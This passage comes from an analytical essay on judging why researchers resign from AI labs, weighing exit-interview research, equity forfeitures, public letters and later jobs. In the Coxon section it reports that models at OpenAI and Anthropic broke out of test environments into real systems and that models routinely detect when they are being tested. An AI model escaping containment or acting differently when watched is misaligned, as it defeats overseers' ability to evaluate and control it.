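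People who conduct exit interviews seem less worried about leavers' honesty than people who study the interviews. In *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, Johns surveyed 57 practitioners in Australia, recruited through their own networks. Two-thirds thought leavers were extremely honest, and another 23.5% thought they were somewhat honest.

### From the exit interview to the public letter

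These findings apply only partly to resignation posts, so an observer can't assume that leavers understate their complaints.

A leaver's former manager and friends still at the lab will read her public letter, so she still has reasons to be polite. But journalists, other employers, donors and strangers will read it too, and some of them will reward a strong statement. If she responds to both pressures, she would write gently about her employer while describing the general danger in alarming terms. Readers could then underestimate how much she objected to her managers and overestimate how much that danger had to do with her exit.

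The socially acceptable reason for leaving may also be different at AI labs. In the exit-interview research it is higher pay, which Knouse gives as an example of a socially desirable reason that can cover a less flattering one. Where many people believe that AI could kill everyone, leaving over safety looks better than leaving for more money, so a researcher might mention safety for the same reason that a clerk at Campion's university might mention pay. Among people who think such fears are silly, the pressure would be the reverse, and a worried researcher might say that she wanted a new challenge.

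An unpleasant relationship with a boss is embarrassing in either community, so personal conflict is the motive an observer should least expect in a farewell post. Its absence from the post is very weak evidence that there was no conflict.

Selection makes the comparison even harder. Exit interviews miss some leavers, since only about half of the practitioners in Johns's survey said their organisation held one with everyone who left. But public letters come only from leavers who want to publish them. The letters that become famous come from an unusual group, so they are not a representative sample of why people leave AI labs.

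### When a sincere account is wrong

Even leavers who don't shade their reasons may not know what they are. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't observe what caused their own behaviour and instead give the explanation that seems plausible.

In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

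Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by drawing on shared ideas about why people do things. They did not think that people are always wrong about themselves, since a plausible explanation is often the true one. A researcher whose friends all discuss AI risk has one such idea close at hand. Suppose she became exhausted, quarrelled with her team leader and read a frightening evaluation in the same month. When she asks herself why she quit, she may settle on the evaluation because her friends would find that explanation the most natural, and she would sincerely believe it. Someone whose friends talk mostly about share prices might go through the same month and conclude that it was time to cash out.

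Choosing stockings takes a minute and matters little, while a resignation can take a year of thought, so someone who has debated leaving for months has more to go on when she explains her choice. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller, who replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978, also pointed out that no single shopper could have seen the effect of position, because it appeared only when researchers compared many shoppers.

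Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a great deal about themselves that others do not, including what they were paying attention to, how they felt and what they planned. So a leaver can probably report accurately that she kept thinking about the test results, or that she drafted a resignation letter in March. She is less reliable on whether she would have stayed if the results had been better, which is what the deciding-motive test requires.

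### What safety language can bring

Attention is the most visible reward for leavers who give a warning. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared three resignation posts. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about 1 million views in 48 hours. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Jacob Coxon's passed 100 million within days.

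Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre near them, and politicians of both parties were ready to respond. He also draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right or wrong.

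The size of the audience is also weak evidence about his motive. Only the audience he expected could have tempted him, and the earlier posts gave nobody reason to expect 100 million views. But people who resign after September 2026 have seen that such an audience is possible, and each famous resignation may make the next one slightly less informative. Suppose, as with Marta, that 60% of leavers moved by risk belief publish a warning and 30% of other leavers do. If the prospect of fame raised those shares to 70% and 50%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to 1.4. An observer who initially saw a 20% chance that risk belief moved the leaver would raise it to 26% after reading the warning, instead of 33%.

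Leaving can also improve a person's moral standing. Someone who has spent years building a technology her friends distrust can regain their good opinion by resigning publicly. A public record of concern is also useful if she wants to work for a safety organisation, advise a government or raise money for a research institute. But someone who resigned because she thought AI might kill everyone would want the same jobs, since they would let her try to prevent it. A later job in AI safety is therefore consistent with both sincere fear and self-interest, and it is suspicious only if it is much more attractive than the job she left.

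People who leave can also cite safety to make a defeat look more dignified. Imagine that two research directors at a lab compete for the same computing budget, and the one who wanted it for safety experiments loses and resigns. He could truthfully say that the company stopped prioritising safety, but this would leave out that he lost a fight over resources and might have stayed if he had been in charge. Such disputes are common enough among the well-known exits that it is hard to draw a sharp line between beliefs about risk and struggles for power. Lichtenberg's list of safety-motivated departures includes Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who resigned in May 2024 after disputes over safety and after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

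Someone who leaves after losing a power struggle may still be sincere about AI risk. The director who lost the budget may have wanted it because he was afraid of what the company was building. Losing gives someone a reason to make his exit sound principled, but a sincere person whom the leadership ignored would lose too.

### What silence can bring

Most of the reasons Johns's ten editors gave for holding back apply at AI labs, and some apply more strongly. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a researcher who offends one of them loses a larger share of her possible employers than an editor would. Some leavers also return to their old lab, as Lilian Weng's reported return to OpenAI suggests. Friends who stay behind may have to answer reporters' questions about a leaver's accusations, or managers may trust them less.

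Some leavers also have a financial reason not to criticise their former company, because they still hold its stock. Before May 2024, people who refused to promise silence in OpenAI's exit agreements could lose their vested shares.

An employer can also reduce criticism without a contract, by being pleasant. König and colleagues surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job. The 67 who had had an exit interview felt more attached to their former employer and were less willing to complain about it, and the difference was linked to how fairly they felt they had been treated as they left. The interviews may not have caused this, because the chance of getting one depended on how the person had resigned. People who resign graciously may be treated better as they go and may also have fewer complaints to begin with. Either way, a lab that warmly thanks a departing researcher may hear less criticism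 from her afterwards.

A bland farewell is more informative when the person had less to lose by saying more. If a researcher with no shares, no plans to return to the industry and no friends at the company leaves without criticising it, it is a little more likely that she had little to criticise.

### How employers describe an exit

Companies have reason to prefer a personal explanation for a researcher's departure, because it gives investors nothing to ask about and recruits nothing to worry about. CNN noted in February 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading towards stock market listings that would invite intense scrutiny of how they operate.

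There were competing descriptions of several exits that month. At Elon Musk's xAI, two co-founders announced within 24 hours of each other that they were leaving, and at least five other employees had announced departures over the previous week. It was unclear why the co-founders left. Musk wrote that the company had been "reorganized" to grow faster, which had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". His wording suggests the company pushed some people out, although the employees' announcements suggest they chose to leave.

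A departure can be partly a resignation and partly a dismissal. Campion argued that researchers should place exits on a scale from voluntary to involuntary instead of sorting them into two groups, because many people agree to quit after a disagreement with management or shortly before the company would have dismissed them. If someone would have lost the job anyway, their belief about AI risk can't have decided whether they stayed, however strongly they held it.

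OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, one of its senior safety executives, is further along that scale. CNN, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI fired her after she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, an accusation she called "absolutely false", and that the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Each side had a lot to gain from its own version, and the two statements alone give an outsider almost no reason to prefer either.

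An employer's account still deserves some weight. At the university Campion studied, supervisors and leavers gave at least one of the same reasons in 97.5% of cases, so supervisors were usually well informed, but they overlooked leavers' dissatisfaction with them. The leaders of a lab may likewise know that an engineer wanted to live closer to her family, but be unlikely to mention that she had stopped trusting them.

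### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. Some news reports described him as the company's head of safeguards, but Anthropic told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction served Anthropic's interest by making his departure look less important, but former colleagues could contradict it if it were false. It also affects how much outsiders can learn from the letter, because the head of one research team sees less of a company's major decisions than the person responsible for all of its safety work.

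He wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril", though he did not blame AI alone. He came closest to criticizing Anthropic when he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". CNN called the letter cryptic and its references to the company vague, and noted that he gave no reason for leaving except that it was clear to him that the time had come.

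An outsider could check little, if anything, in these remarks. The sentence about values would be false only if living by one's values were easy. It could refer to Anthropic skipping a safety test, to commercial pressure in general, or to Sharma's disappointment with himself. "Our" might mean the company, its staff or everyone.

Readers still inferred that Sharma resigned over safety. Lichtenberg counts the resignation among the notable safety-motivated exits since 2023, although Sharma gave no reason for it, according to CNN. The inference is understandable, because Sharma worked on AI safety and wrote about peril and values as he left an AI company. But much of the evidence for it comes from his job title. If an accountant at Anthropic had sent the same letter, fewer people would have read it as a verdict on the company's safety work.

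The letter's vagueness doesn't count against his sincerity either. He may have been protecting colleagues or respecting confidentiality, or he may have felt a broad unease about the state of the world that no single decision at Anthropic had caused. The letter is decent evidence that he believed AI was risky in some way, since few people who are relaxed about AI would write it. It is much weaker evidence that this belief was a deciding motive for leaving. One way to test that is to ask what Anthropic could have changed to keep him, and the quoted passages don't suggest an answer.

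### Zoë Hitzig's article

The same week, Hitzig announced in a New York Times essay that she was resigning after two years as a researcher at OpenAI. She had "deep reservations" about the company's emerging plan to sell advertising, because people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationship problems and their beliefs about God, thinking they were talking to a program with no ulterior motive. She warned that advertising based on that archive could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent.

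Parts of Hitzig's warning are easy to check. Outsiders can see whether OpenAI has an advertising business, and the company can say publicly what information the advertisements draw on. Outsiders can also compare its later conduct with what she feared. Her prediction of manipulation is harder to test because, by her account, the tools to understand it don't exist. Researchers who found no manipulation could not be sure that they had looked in the right way.

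The complaint would also explain why she left that month after two years at OpenAI, because the business plan was new, whereas the peril of the world was much the same in January. OpenAI could have addressed the complaint by dropping the advertising or keeping the conversations out of it. Her essay suggests that she might then have stayed, but it doesn't prove that she would have, because she may have had other reasons that she didn't publish.

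Hitzig described harm to privacy and to people's ability to make up their own minds, not catastrophic risk. Some arguments connect this harm to catastrophe, for example that AI systems skilled at manipulation could help someone seize power, but her reported objection doesn't depend on them. She belongs in a count of people who left an AI lab on grounds of conscience, but not in a count of those who left because they feared catastrophe.

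News coverage makes that mistake easy. CNN presented both resignations, along with the xAI departures, as part of one wave of staff "loudly ringing the alarm bell". One of the two who resigned had written broadly about a world in crisis, the other had objected to advertising, and the xAI founders had not explained why they left. A reader who saw only the headline count could think that many insiders had warned about the same thing.

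Hitzig's statement is the less alarming of the two, but it is better evidence of its author's motive. A detailed complaint is riskier to invent than a vague one because the employer can rebut it and former colleagues can contradict it.

### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

Some people dismiss all such warnings as advertising. On this view, saying that AI might destroy the world also tells investors and customers that it is extraordinarily powerful, which makes them want to buy it. CNN made a mild version of this argument, noting that some doomsday predictions come from AI executives, who stand to make money if people think their products are powerful. Its example was Matt Shumer, chief executive of the AI company HyperWrite, whose essay told readers that AI had already made some technology jobs obsolete and that their jobs were next.

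Someone in Shumer's position has this incentive, which is a good reason to discount what he says about his own industry's products. It is less clear how the incentive would work for people who resign, since they no longer draw a salary from the company and may be taking a job elsewhere. If a leaver is part of a marketing effort, either the company has arranged it with her or she is promoting its products for her own reasons.

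The content of the warnings is often poor advertising as well. Hitzig told the public that it could not trust ChatGPT with its secrets, which a company selling a chatbot would not want people to hear. Evan Hubinger, replying to Coxon, said that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His remark implies that such systems are coming, which fits the marketing theory, but customers and regulators also learn from it that the company isn't ready for them.

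Warnings can also bring political trouble for AI companies. Within about two days of Coxon's post, according to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a British member of parliament had proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on legislation to pause AI development. A company that wanted publicity could find safer ways to get it. Defenders of the marketing theory can reply that regulation sometimes helps large companies, because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals cannot. That might make a licensing scheme attractive to an established lab, but it is a less convincing explanation for why a lab would encourage talk of a ban.

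How companies respond also provides some evidence about whether departure letters serve as marketing. If Sharma's letter had been useful publicity, Anthropic would have had a reason to present him as one of the most important safety figures in the industry. Instead, it told reporters that his role had been narrower than they thought. Anthropic might have played down his role as a subtler form of publicity, but if both boasting and modesty count as signs of marketing, nothing the company says can test the theory.

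These replies don't rule out a weaker form of the suspicion. A company can benefit from a warning that nobody planned as marketing, and staff who spend years hearing that their work will transform the world may come to believe it partly because it makes their work important. They would then be sincere about the danger while overestimating the technology. That possibility bears on whether their warnings are accurate, but it isn't evidence about why they left.

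The suspicion about motive is more plausible when a leaver still owns shares. She would profit if her warning made the company look more powerful, but lose money if it frightened off investors or led to strict laws. Even she would find it hard to predict which effect would be larger.

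## Money given up and money kept

Jacob Coxon responded to the suspicion that warnings about AI risk are marketing by telling Axios, the day after he resigned, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, but he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In seven posts on X on 8 September 2026, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted nobody else to get there first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

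He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months, short of the six-month vesting cliff. Axios did not report the size of the grant he lost or the value of the OpenAI shares he kept. Without those figures, nobody can say how much he gave up, in dollars or as a share of his wealth.

Anthropic was close to a stock market listing when Coxon left. It had filed confidentially in June, and The Information reported in July that the company was considering an unusual plan for staff to sell shares after the listing. The day after Coxon resigned, Nolan reported that Anthropic was aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. It listed on 19 November. Based on the dates Coxon gave, his first shares would have vested about two weeks earlier, in early November.

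Some critics dispute those dates. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), relays a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July and a claim by critics that he lasted only six weeks. If he did start in July, he left about four months before his first shares would have vested, instead of two. He would still have left with nothing vested at Anthropic, but he would have given up less that he had already worked for.

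#### Two readings of the lost shares

Ynetnews reported that Coxon's supporters took the timing and the lost money as evidence that he was not acting for financial gain. The forfeiture is strong evidence that he did not join Anthropic to collect shares before the listing, since someone with that aim would have waited two more months.

He still held OpenAI shares, so he could have gained from harming Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. But he was harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, and his posts suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI models might be necessary, which would probably reduce the value of both companies. This makes it less likely that he was trying to protect his shares.

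The shares matter more as a financial cushion. A researcher with valuable OpenAI stock can afford to give up a new grant, and OpenAI's 2026 buyback included former employees, so Coxon may have been able to sell some of his. The more stock or cash he had, the less his forfeiture shows about how strongly he felt.

Others questioned whether he had personal motives, which Ynetnews did not specify. The new job may have gone badly. Many people discover after about four months that they have made a mistake, and a dislike of the work or the team could have made two more months unbearable. But people who leave unhappy or with a grudge against their managers seldom praise the employer, and Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

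Another possibility is that Coxon wanted attention. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts that cover AI policy had shared the thread within 15 minutes. He therefore seems to have arranged some of the publicity in advance. But paddo pointed out that anyone leaving with a message would do the same, so the planning does little to show whether he wanted fame or wanted to warn the public.

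Giving up the money may also have been useful to Coxon. A sincere researcher could have waited until November, resigned then and donated the shares to a safety organisation. Two more months of one person's work would probably have made little difference to the danger. Leaving early let Coxon say that he had nothing to gain, and he told a reporter so within a day. An honest person would value that credibility because it makes a warning more persuasive, and an attention-seeker would value it too. The simplest explanation for his early exit is still that he thought the matter was urgent, but it isn't the only one.

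#### What he said he had not seen

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would have to cut corners later, because a company under pressure to race has to "skip steps in the oversight process". Ynetnews described his posts as accusing the companies of deliberately compromising on oversight and testing, which is a broader claim than the one he made in the interview.

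The admission makes him more believable, because he could have hinted at a scandal to justify his exit or attract more attention, and few outsiders could have contradicted him. It also limits what anyone can learn about Anthropic from his exit, since he left over where he thought the industry was heading, not over something he had watched the company do.

The race between the labs was just as obvious in the spring, when by his own account Coxon moved from one of them to the other. If the race was his deciding motive for leaving, something should have changed after he joined. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that in the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Coxon cited these incidents to Axios. He said his breaking point was the combination of competitive pressure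 and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He also said that models detecting when someone is testing them was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". He may have come to see more danger after he took the job, or he may have already been unhappy and found in the incidents a good reason to go.

Within days of Coxon's resignation, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that AI development needed to slow down. If he had only wanted leaders to admit the danger, he might have had less reason to stay away. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that pacing development did not mean halting the training of models, which fell short of the ban Coxon had raised. Coxon stayed out, but this is weak evidence about why he left, because returning so soon after such a public exit would also have been embarrassing.

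#### What he has done since

Coxon gave interviews to Axios, WIRED and CNN, and Gizmodo wrote about his media tour. He acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, so he probably took less legal risk than someone who leaves and publishes internal documents.

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear. He spoke more strongly there than in some of his September interviews. He said that AI companies had a start-up mindset of moving fast, breaking things and fixing them later, and that on the current path he thought it "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI. In September he had told WIRED that he did not believe Anthropic was cutting corners.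 He may have been describing the industry as a whole at the hearing, but a person who comes to represent a cause in public also has reasons to make stronger claims. His statements from the week he resigned are therefore better evidence of why he left.

The resignation did bring him status. Izaguirre (2026), in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, describes him as a little-known engineer who had become a leading voice for regulation, and names no new employer. That influence is equally consistent with wanting attention and with wanting to slow AI down.

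Menin's bill, which is before the council, would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay after reported violations. It can hardly explain Coxon's exit, because he said he had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic. But if it became law, a researcher with a serious accusation might recover the value of the shares she gave up, or more. That could persuade frightened people to come forward, but it would also make giving up shares weaker evidence of their motives.

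### OpenAI's exit agreements

Coxon gave up shares that he had not yet earned. OpenAI's old exit agreements put at risk shares that leavers had already earned.

In May 2024, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* that the company's paperwork told leavers to sign a release within 60 days or lose their vested equity. This equity took the form of units that worked much like shares and entitled staff to part of OpenAI's profits. The release included a promise never to criticise the company and forbade leavers to mention that promise. OpenAI could also bar anyone who refused to sign from later share sales, which would have left them with equity they couldn't easily sell.

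Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. He refused to sign the exit agreement. Estimates of what he stood to lose range from about $1.7 million to $2 million. He put it at 85% or more of his family's net worth in a post on the forum LessWrong.

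Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end, as he confirmed that May. After Piper's first report, Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then found Altman's signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take it back. OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from it, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

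People disagree about whether he gave up $2 million or nothing, but his motives are better judged by what he expected to lose when he refused. The agreement was secret, and he had little reason to think that a public scandal would force OpenAI to back down within weeks. Unless he was unusually good at predicting the company's behaviour, he expected to lose the money.

Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is strong evidence of how much he valued being free to criticise OpenAI. It doesn't show how much it took to make him quit, although people usually cite it for that, because he had already decided to leave when he faced the choice. A person who resigned over a job title could also refuse to sign, out of pride or because he thought the contract was outrageous. Still, somebody with no serious criticism to make would have lost little by signing, and very few people would risk most of their family's wealth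 to keep a right they did not mean to use. Together with his stated reason, the refusal makes his beliefs about AI risk a likely deciding motive.

The financial cost of refusing to sign was also unusually clear. He could have kept the equity by signing, without doing any more work, and a new employer was unlikely to have offered him a matching sum for refusing.

Because of the agreements, silence from people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content. Silence from people who left later is slightly better evidence, because most of them no longer had to choose between talking and keeping their equity. For the same reason, public criticism from someone who left later is weaker evidence of conviction than Kokotajlo's was.

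### How to price an exit

The cost of leaving a job is the value of staying minus the value of the best alternative. News reports often give only the face value of the lost grant, which can be much higher than that cost.

Suppose Lena, a researcher at an AI lab, has a grant of 48,000 shares in the lab worth $100 each, or $4.8 million. The shares vest at 1,000 a month over four years, with a six-month cliff. She also earns a salary of $30,000 a month. She resigns after four months.

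If she had waited two more months, 6,000 shares worth $600,000 would have vested at once. Of that, $400,000 was for the four months she had already worked and $200,000 was for the two months still to come. The other $4.2 million was pay for the following three and a half years. She has lost the chance to earn it, but she can do paid work for somebody else during that time.

The table shows what leaving costs her under three alternatives. A charity would pay her $15,000 a month. A rival lab would match both her salary and her monthly shares, and for simplicity we assume she stays there past its own vesting cliff.

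| What Lena does instead | Cost of leaving now and not in two months | Cost of leaving now and not after the full four years |
|---|---|---|
| No paid work | $660,000 | $6.12 million |
| Job at a charity | $630,000 | $5.46 million |
| Job at the rival lab | $400,000 | $400,000 |

A headline that she "walked away from $4.8 million" would match none of these figures. If she went to the rival, she would lose only the $400,000 she had built up since she started, and a signing bonus of that size would fully offset the loss.

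The first column is about why an employee did not wait to leave, and the second is about why they left at all. Most of the argument over Coxon has been about why he did not wait, because he was so close to his vesting cliff. If Anthropic's grants vest evenly over four years, he would have received an eighth of his grant by waiting, and the rest would have required years of work that he says he thought was dangerous.

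The amount Lena gives up by resigning also depends on how likely she thinks she is to be dismissed. If she thought there was a one-in-four chance that the lab would dismiss her before the cliff, the $600,000 would be worth $450,000 to her. If she knew the lab would dismiss her the next day, she would give up nothing by resigning first. Share prices add more uncertainty, especially when they move as sharply as Anthropic's did just after its listing.

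#### Why the same sum means less to a rich person

Dollars are a poor measure of sacrifice when people differ greatly in wealth. Economists often assume that the effect of a gain or loss depends on its size relative to the person's wealth. In the simplest version, satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction.

Suppose Lena has $300,000 in savings. The $600,000 of shares she gives up by leaving early would have tripled her wealth to $900,000. For a colleague with $30 million, the same shares would have added 2%. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10 and that of 1.02 is about 0.02, so on this measure Lena's sacrifice is about 55 times as large. Her colleague would have to give up $60 million to match it.

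On the same assumption, someone with $30 million would have to risk $25.5 million to match the 85% that Kokotajlo thought he was risking. Coxon can't be compared this way because the size of his grant and the value of his OpenAI shares are not available.

The logarithm is only a convenient guess about how people value money. Some rich people hate losing even small sums, and some people with modest savings care very little about getting rich. But the general point holds for any reasonable formula.

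### When people leave just after they get paid

Suppose a lab usually loses 10 researchers a month and loses 40 in the month after a share sale. The sale probably affected the timing of about 30 of those departures. Some of these people may have stayed only for the money, while others had long wanted to go and were waiting for the sale or the savings it gave them.

These explanations are hard to tell apart for any one person, but records from before the sale can help tell them apart for a group. Suppose the lab had 1,000 researchers, and 200 had signed an internal letter about safety a year before the sale. If worry had nothing to do with the 30 additional departures, about 6 of the people who left should have signed the letter. If 15 had signed it, the sale probably freed worried people to leave. An observer would still need to check that the signatories weren't just the longest-serving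 staff, who would have had the most shares to sell.

An employee who leaves before a sale looks principled, but she may own too few shares to care, or a rival may have promised to compensate her for what she loses.

Anthropic's listing will make departure dates even less useful for judging why people left. The lock-up ends in so many stages that, for about eleven weeks, anyone who leaves, whatever their reason, will do so within four weeks after a date on which staff can sell. Former employees could also sell in the first release, so the dates that tie people to the company are those on which more of their shares vest.

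In September, Nolan reported that OpenAI was preparing to list at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, but that its timetable had slipped towards 2027. Until it lists, its employees cannot be sure when the company will next arrange a share sale or whether it will let former staff take part, so they have more reason than Anthropic's employees to plan a resignation around one.

Money can therefore strongly affect when people leave, even if an observer can learn little from it about why they leave. A researcher who waits six months for $5 million and then resigns over safety has shown that she valued the money more than leaving six months earlier. She may still have been afraid of AI risk, and without that fear she might have stayed another ten years.

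### What people in other jobs give up for their values

Economists and management scholars have found that many people in ordinary jobs accept lower pay for moral reasons, though usually not much lower. If almost nobody did, observers should be suspicious of researchers who say they have.

The best workers tend to get offers with both higher pay and more freedom, so comparing different people can hide the pay that each gives up for freedom. To avoid this problem, Scott Stern collected several job offers made to the same biologists, who had recently finished their training, for *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He found no clear sign of a trade-off when he compared offers across different people, but among offers to the same person, those from employers who let scientists publish their research paid roughly a fifth less.

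Stern's method is close to the one needed to estimate how much money someone gave up by leaving a lab, since it compares a person's options with each other and not with somebody else's. Competing offers to the same AI researchers, from labs they considered more and less careful, would be very informative. But people want to publish partly for their careers and reputations, so the pay discount in Stern's study doesn't purely reflect their values.

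Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu studied a more clearly moral preference in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*. Using Swedish records linking workers to their employers, they found that people earned about 9% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors. The gap was larger among highly skilled workers and grew over time. The researchers think workers accept lower pay because they care about the environment. These records can't fully exclude other explanations, such as differences in the work itself, but the larger gap among skilled workers is interesting because they usually have more jobs to choose from.

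Vanessa Burbano's experiments avoid some of these problems. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016), she advertised real, short jobs in two online labour markets and told some of the workers, chosen at random, about the employer's socially responsible behaviour. Those workers were willing to do the same job for less pay. Because of the random assignment, differences in skill can't explain the result. However, accepting slightly less pay for such a short job doesn't put a worker's career at risk.

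A later experiment by Burbano comes closer to testing moral disagreement with an employer. In *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance* (2021), she hired online workers and told some of them the employer's position on a divisive political question. Workers were less motivated after learning that they disagreed with the employer, but not noticeably more motivated after learning that they agreed. If AI researchers react the same way, a lab that loses its employees' trust over safety may lose more effort from them than it gained from a good reputation.

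Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber studied the opposite case in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*. Using surveys, labour-market records and laboratory experiments, they found that work people considered immoral paid more. In the laboratory, where the researchers controlled the jobs, making the work immoral raised pay. Those who minded immoral work least tended to end up doing it.

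These findings make it plausible that some researchers leave AI labs over their beliefs and accept a real financial loss. They are much less useful for estimating how many would give up $5 million. Applying the Swedish gap of 9% to a package of $5 million a year gives $450,000, but nobody has shown that the percentage holds at that level of pay. The percentage could be much higher, because a researcher who gives up half of such a package still has more than enough to live on. It could also be lower, because a few years at a lab might make her family financially secure for life, which very few ordinary jobs could do.

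An average wage gap also doesn't measure how strongly the most committed people feel. Employers need to offer only enough to fill their jobs, so the gap depends mostly on workers who are close to indifferent between the two kinds of work. Someone who would refuse to work for a coal company at any salary has little effect on it. An average discount of 9% is therefore compatible with a few people being willing to give up almost everything, and the famous resignations may come from those few.

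A decision to stay for a large sum is also much harder to interpret than a decision to stay for an ordinary wage, because a large sum could pay for a lot of safety work. A person who cares only about reducing AI risk could stay at a lab, collect $5 million and give it to people working on safety. That might do more good than resigning, depending on what her work at the lab contributes. Unless an observer knows what she does with the money, he can't conclude from her keeping it that she cares more about herself than about the danger.

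## Where leavers go and what they do next

Outsiders seldom learn how many shares a leaver gave up, but they usually find out where she works next. Her new job shows which of her options she preferred, and it is most informative when little else has changed. If a researcher does the same work at a different company, she probably moved because of something that differs between the two companies, such as pay, managers or attitude to risk. If she also changes the kind of work she does, she may have left because of the old work itself.

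| Destination | Motives it fits | Motives it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Same safety work at a rival | Belief that the old employer handled the danger badly; better pay, resources or managers | Belief that no company should build advanced AI; boredom with the work |
| Capabilities work at a rival | Pay, computing power, status; belief that the rival is more careful | Belief that the work itself is too dangerous |
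| A new company | Ambition, money, founder conflict, disagreement about strategy | Exhaustion; wish for a smaller role |
| A non-profit or public role | Risk belief; wish for influence or moral standing | Pay, unless she is already rich |
| Leaving the field | Belief that nobody should do the work; exhaustion; enough money to stop | Wish for money or status from AI |

Every destination in the table fits at least two motives, and beliefs about AI risk can fit all five destinations. A leaver's new job can therefore make some motives less likely, but it rarely rules out all but one.

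A non-profit or government job usually means a large pay cut. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, noted that the US government could not match private salaries but might attract people who think they would do more good there. Accepting a pay cut is evidence against money as the motive for leaving, but the person may still have wanted influence, which a public post can provide.

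A leaver's public role can also be inside a lab. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Ynetnews reported that he warned, as he took up the post, that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to protect people well enough against losing control of AI. His case shows that joining a lab's board is not always a sign of confidence in the lab.

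Leaving the field altogether is consistent with the strongest form of risk belief, but also with burnout and early retirement. It is the hardest destination to observe, because people who become teachers or look after their children seldom tell technology reporters. It also takes time to confirm. Reports of Jacob Coxon's council testimony named no new employer, but he had resigned only a month earlier and may have been taking a break between jobs.

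### Jan Leike: the same work at a different lab

Jan Leike led OpenAI's "superalignment" team with Ilya Sutskever. The team's task was to understand the risks of future, more powerful AI systems and make sure people could control them. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month.

He wrote that he was going there "to continue the superalignment mission". His new team would study how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check, how a weaker model can train a stronger one, and how AI could do alignment research. Lazzaro thought the new job sounded almost identical to the old one.

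Leike did the same work after leaving OpenAI, so he had not tired of alignment research, and he did not think it was always wrong to work for a company that builds advanced AI. His reason for leaving probably had to do with OpenAI itself, as he had said publicly.

Pay and status also differ between employers, so the move doesn't rule them out as motives. Lazzaro mentioned reports of pay packages as high as $10 million for experienced AI researchers at the time. But Leike's complaint has some support beyond his own account. Fortune had reported that OpenAI never gave the superalignment team the resources it had promised, and the company disbanded the team after its two leaders left.

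A lost fight over computing power could also explain Leike's departure, but that motive is hard to separate from concern about safety because the computing power was for safety research. If OpenAI had provided it, he would have had less reason to think the company was neglecting safety and less reason to feel slighted. His complaint, the broken promise and his new job all fit a belief that OpenAI was handling the danger badly, and that belief was probably a deciding motive. They are much weaker evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

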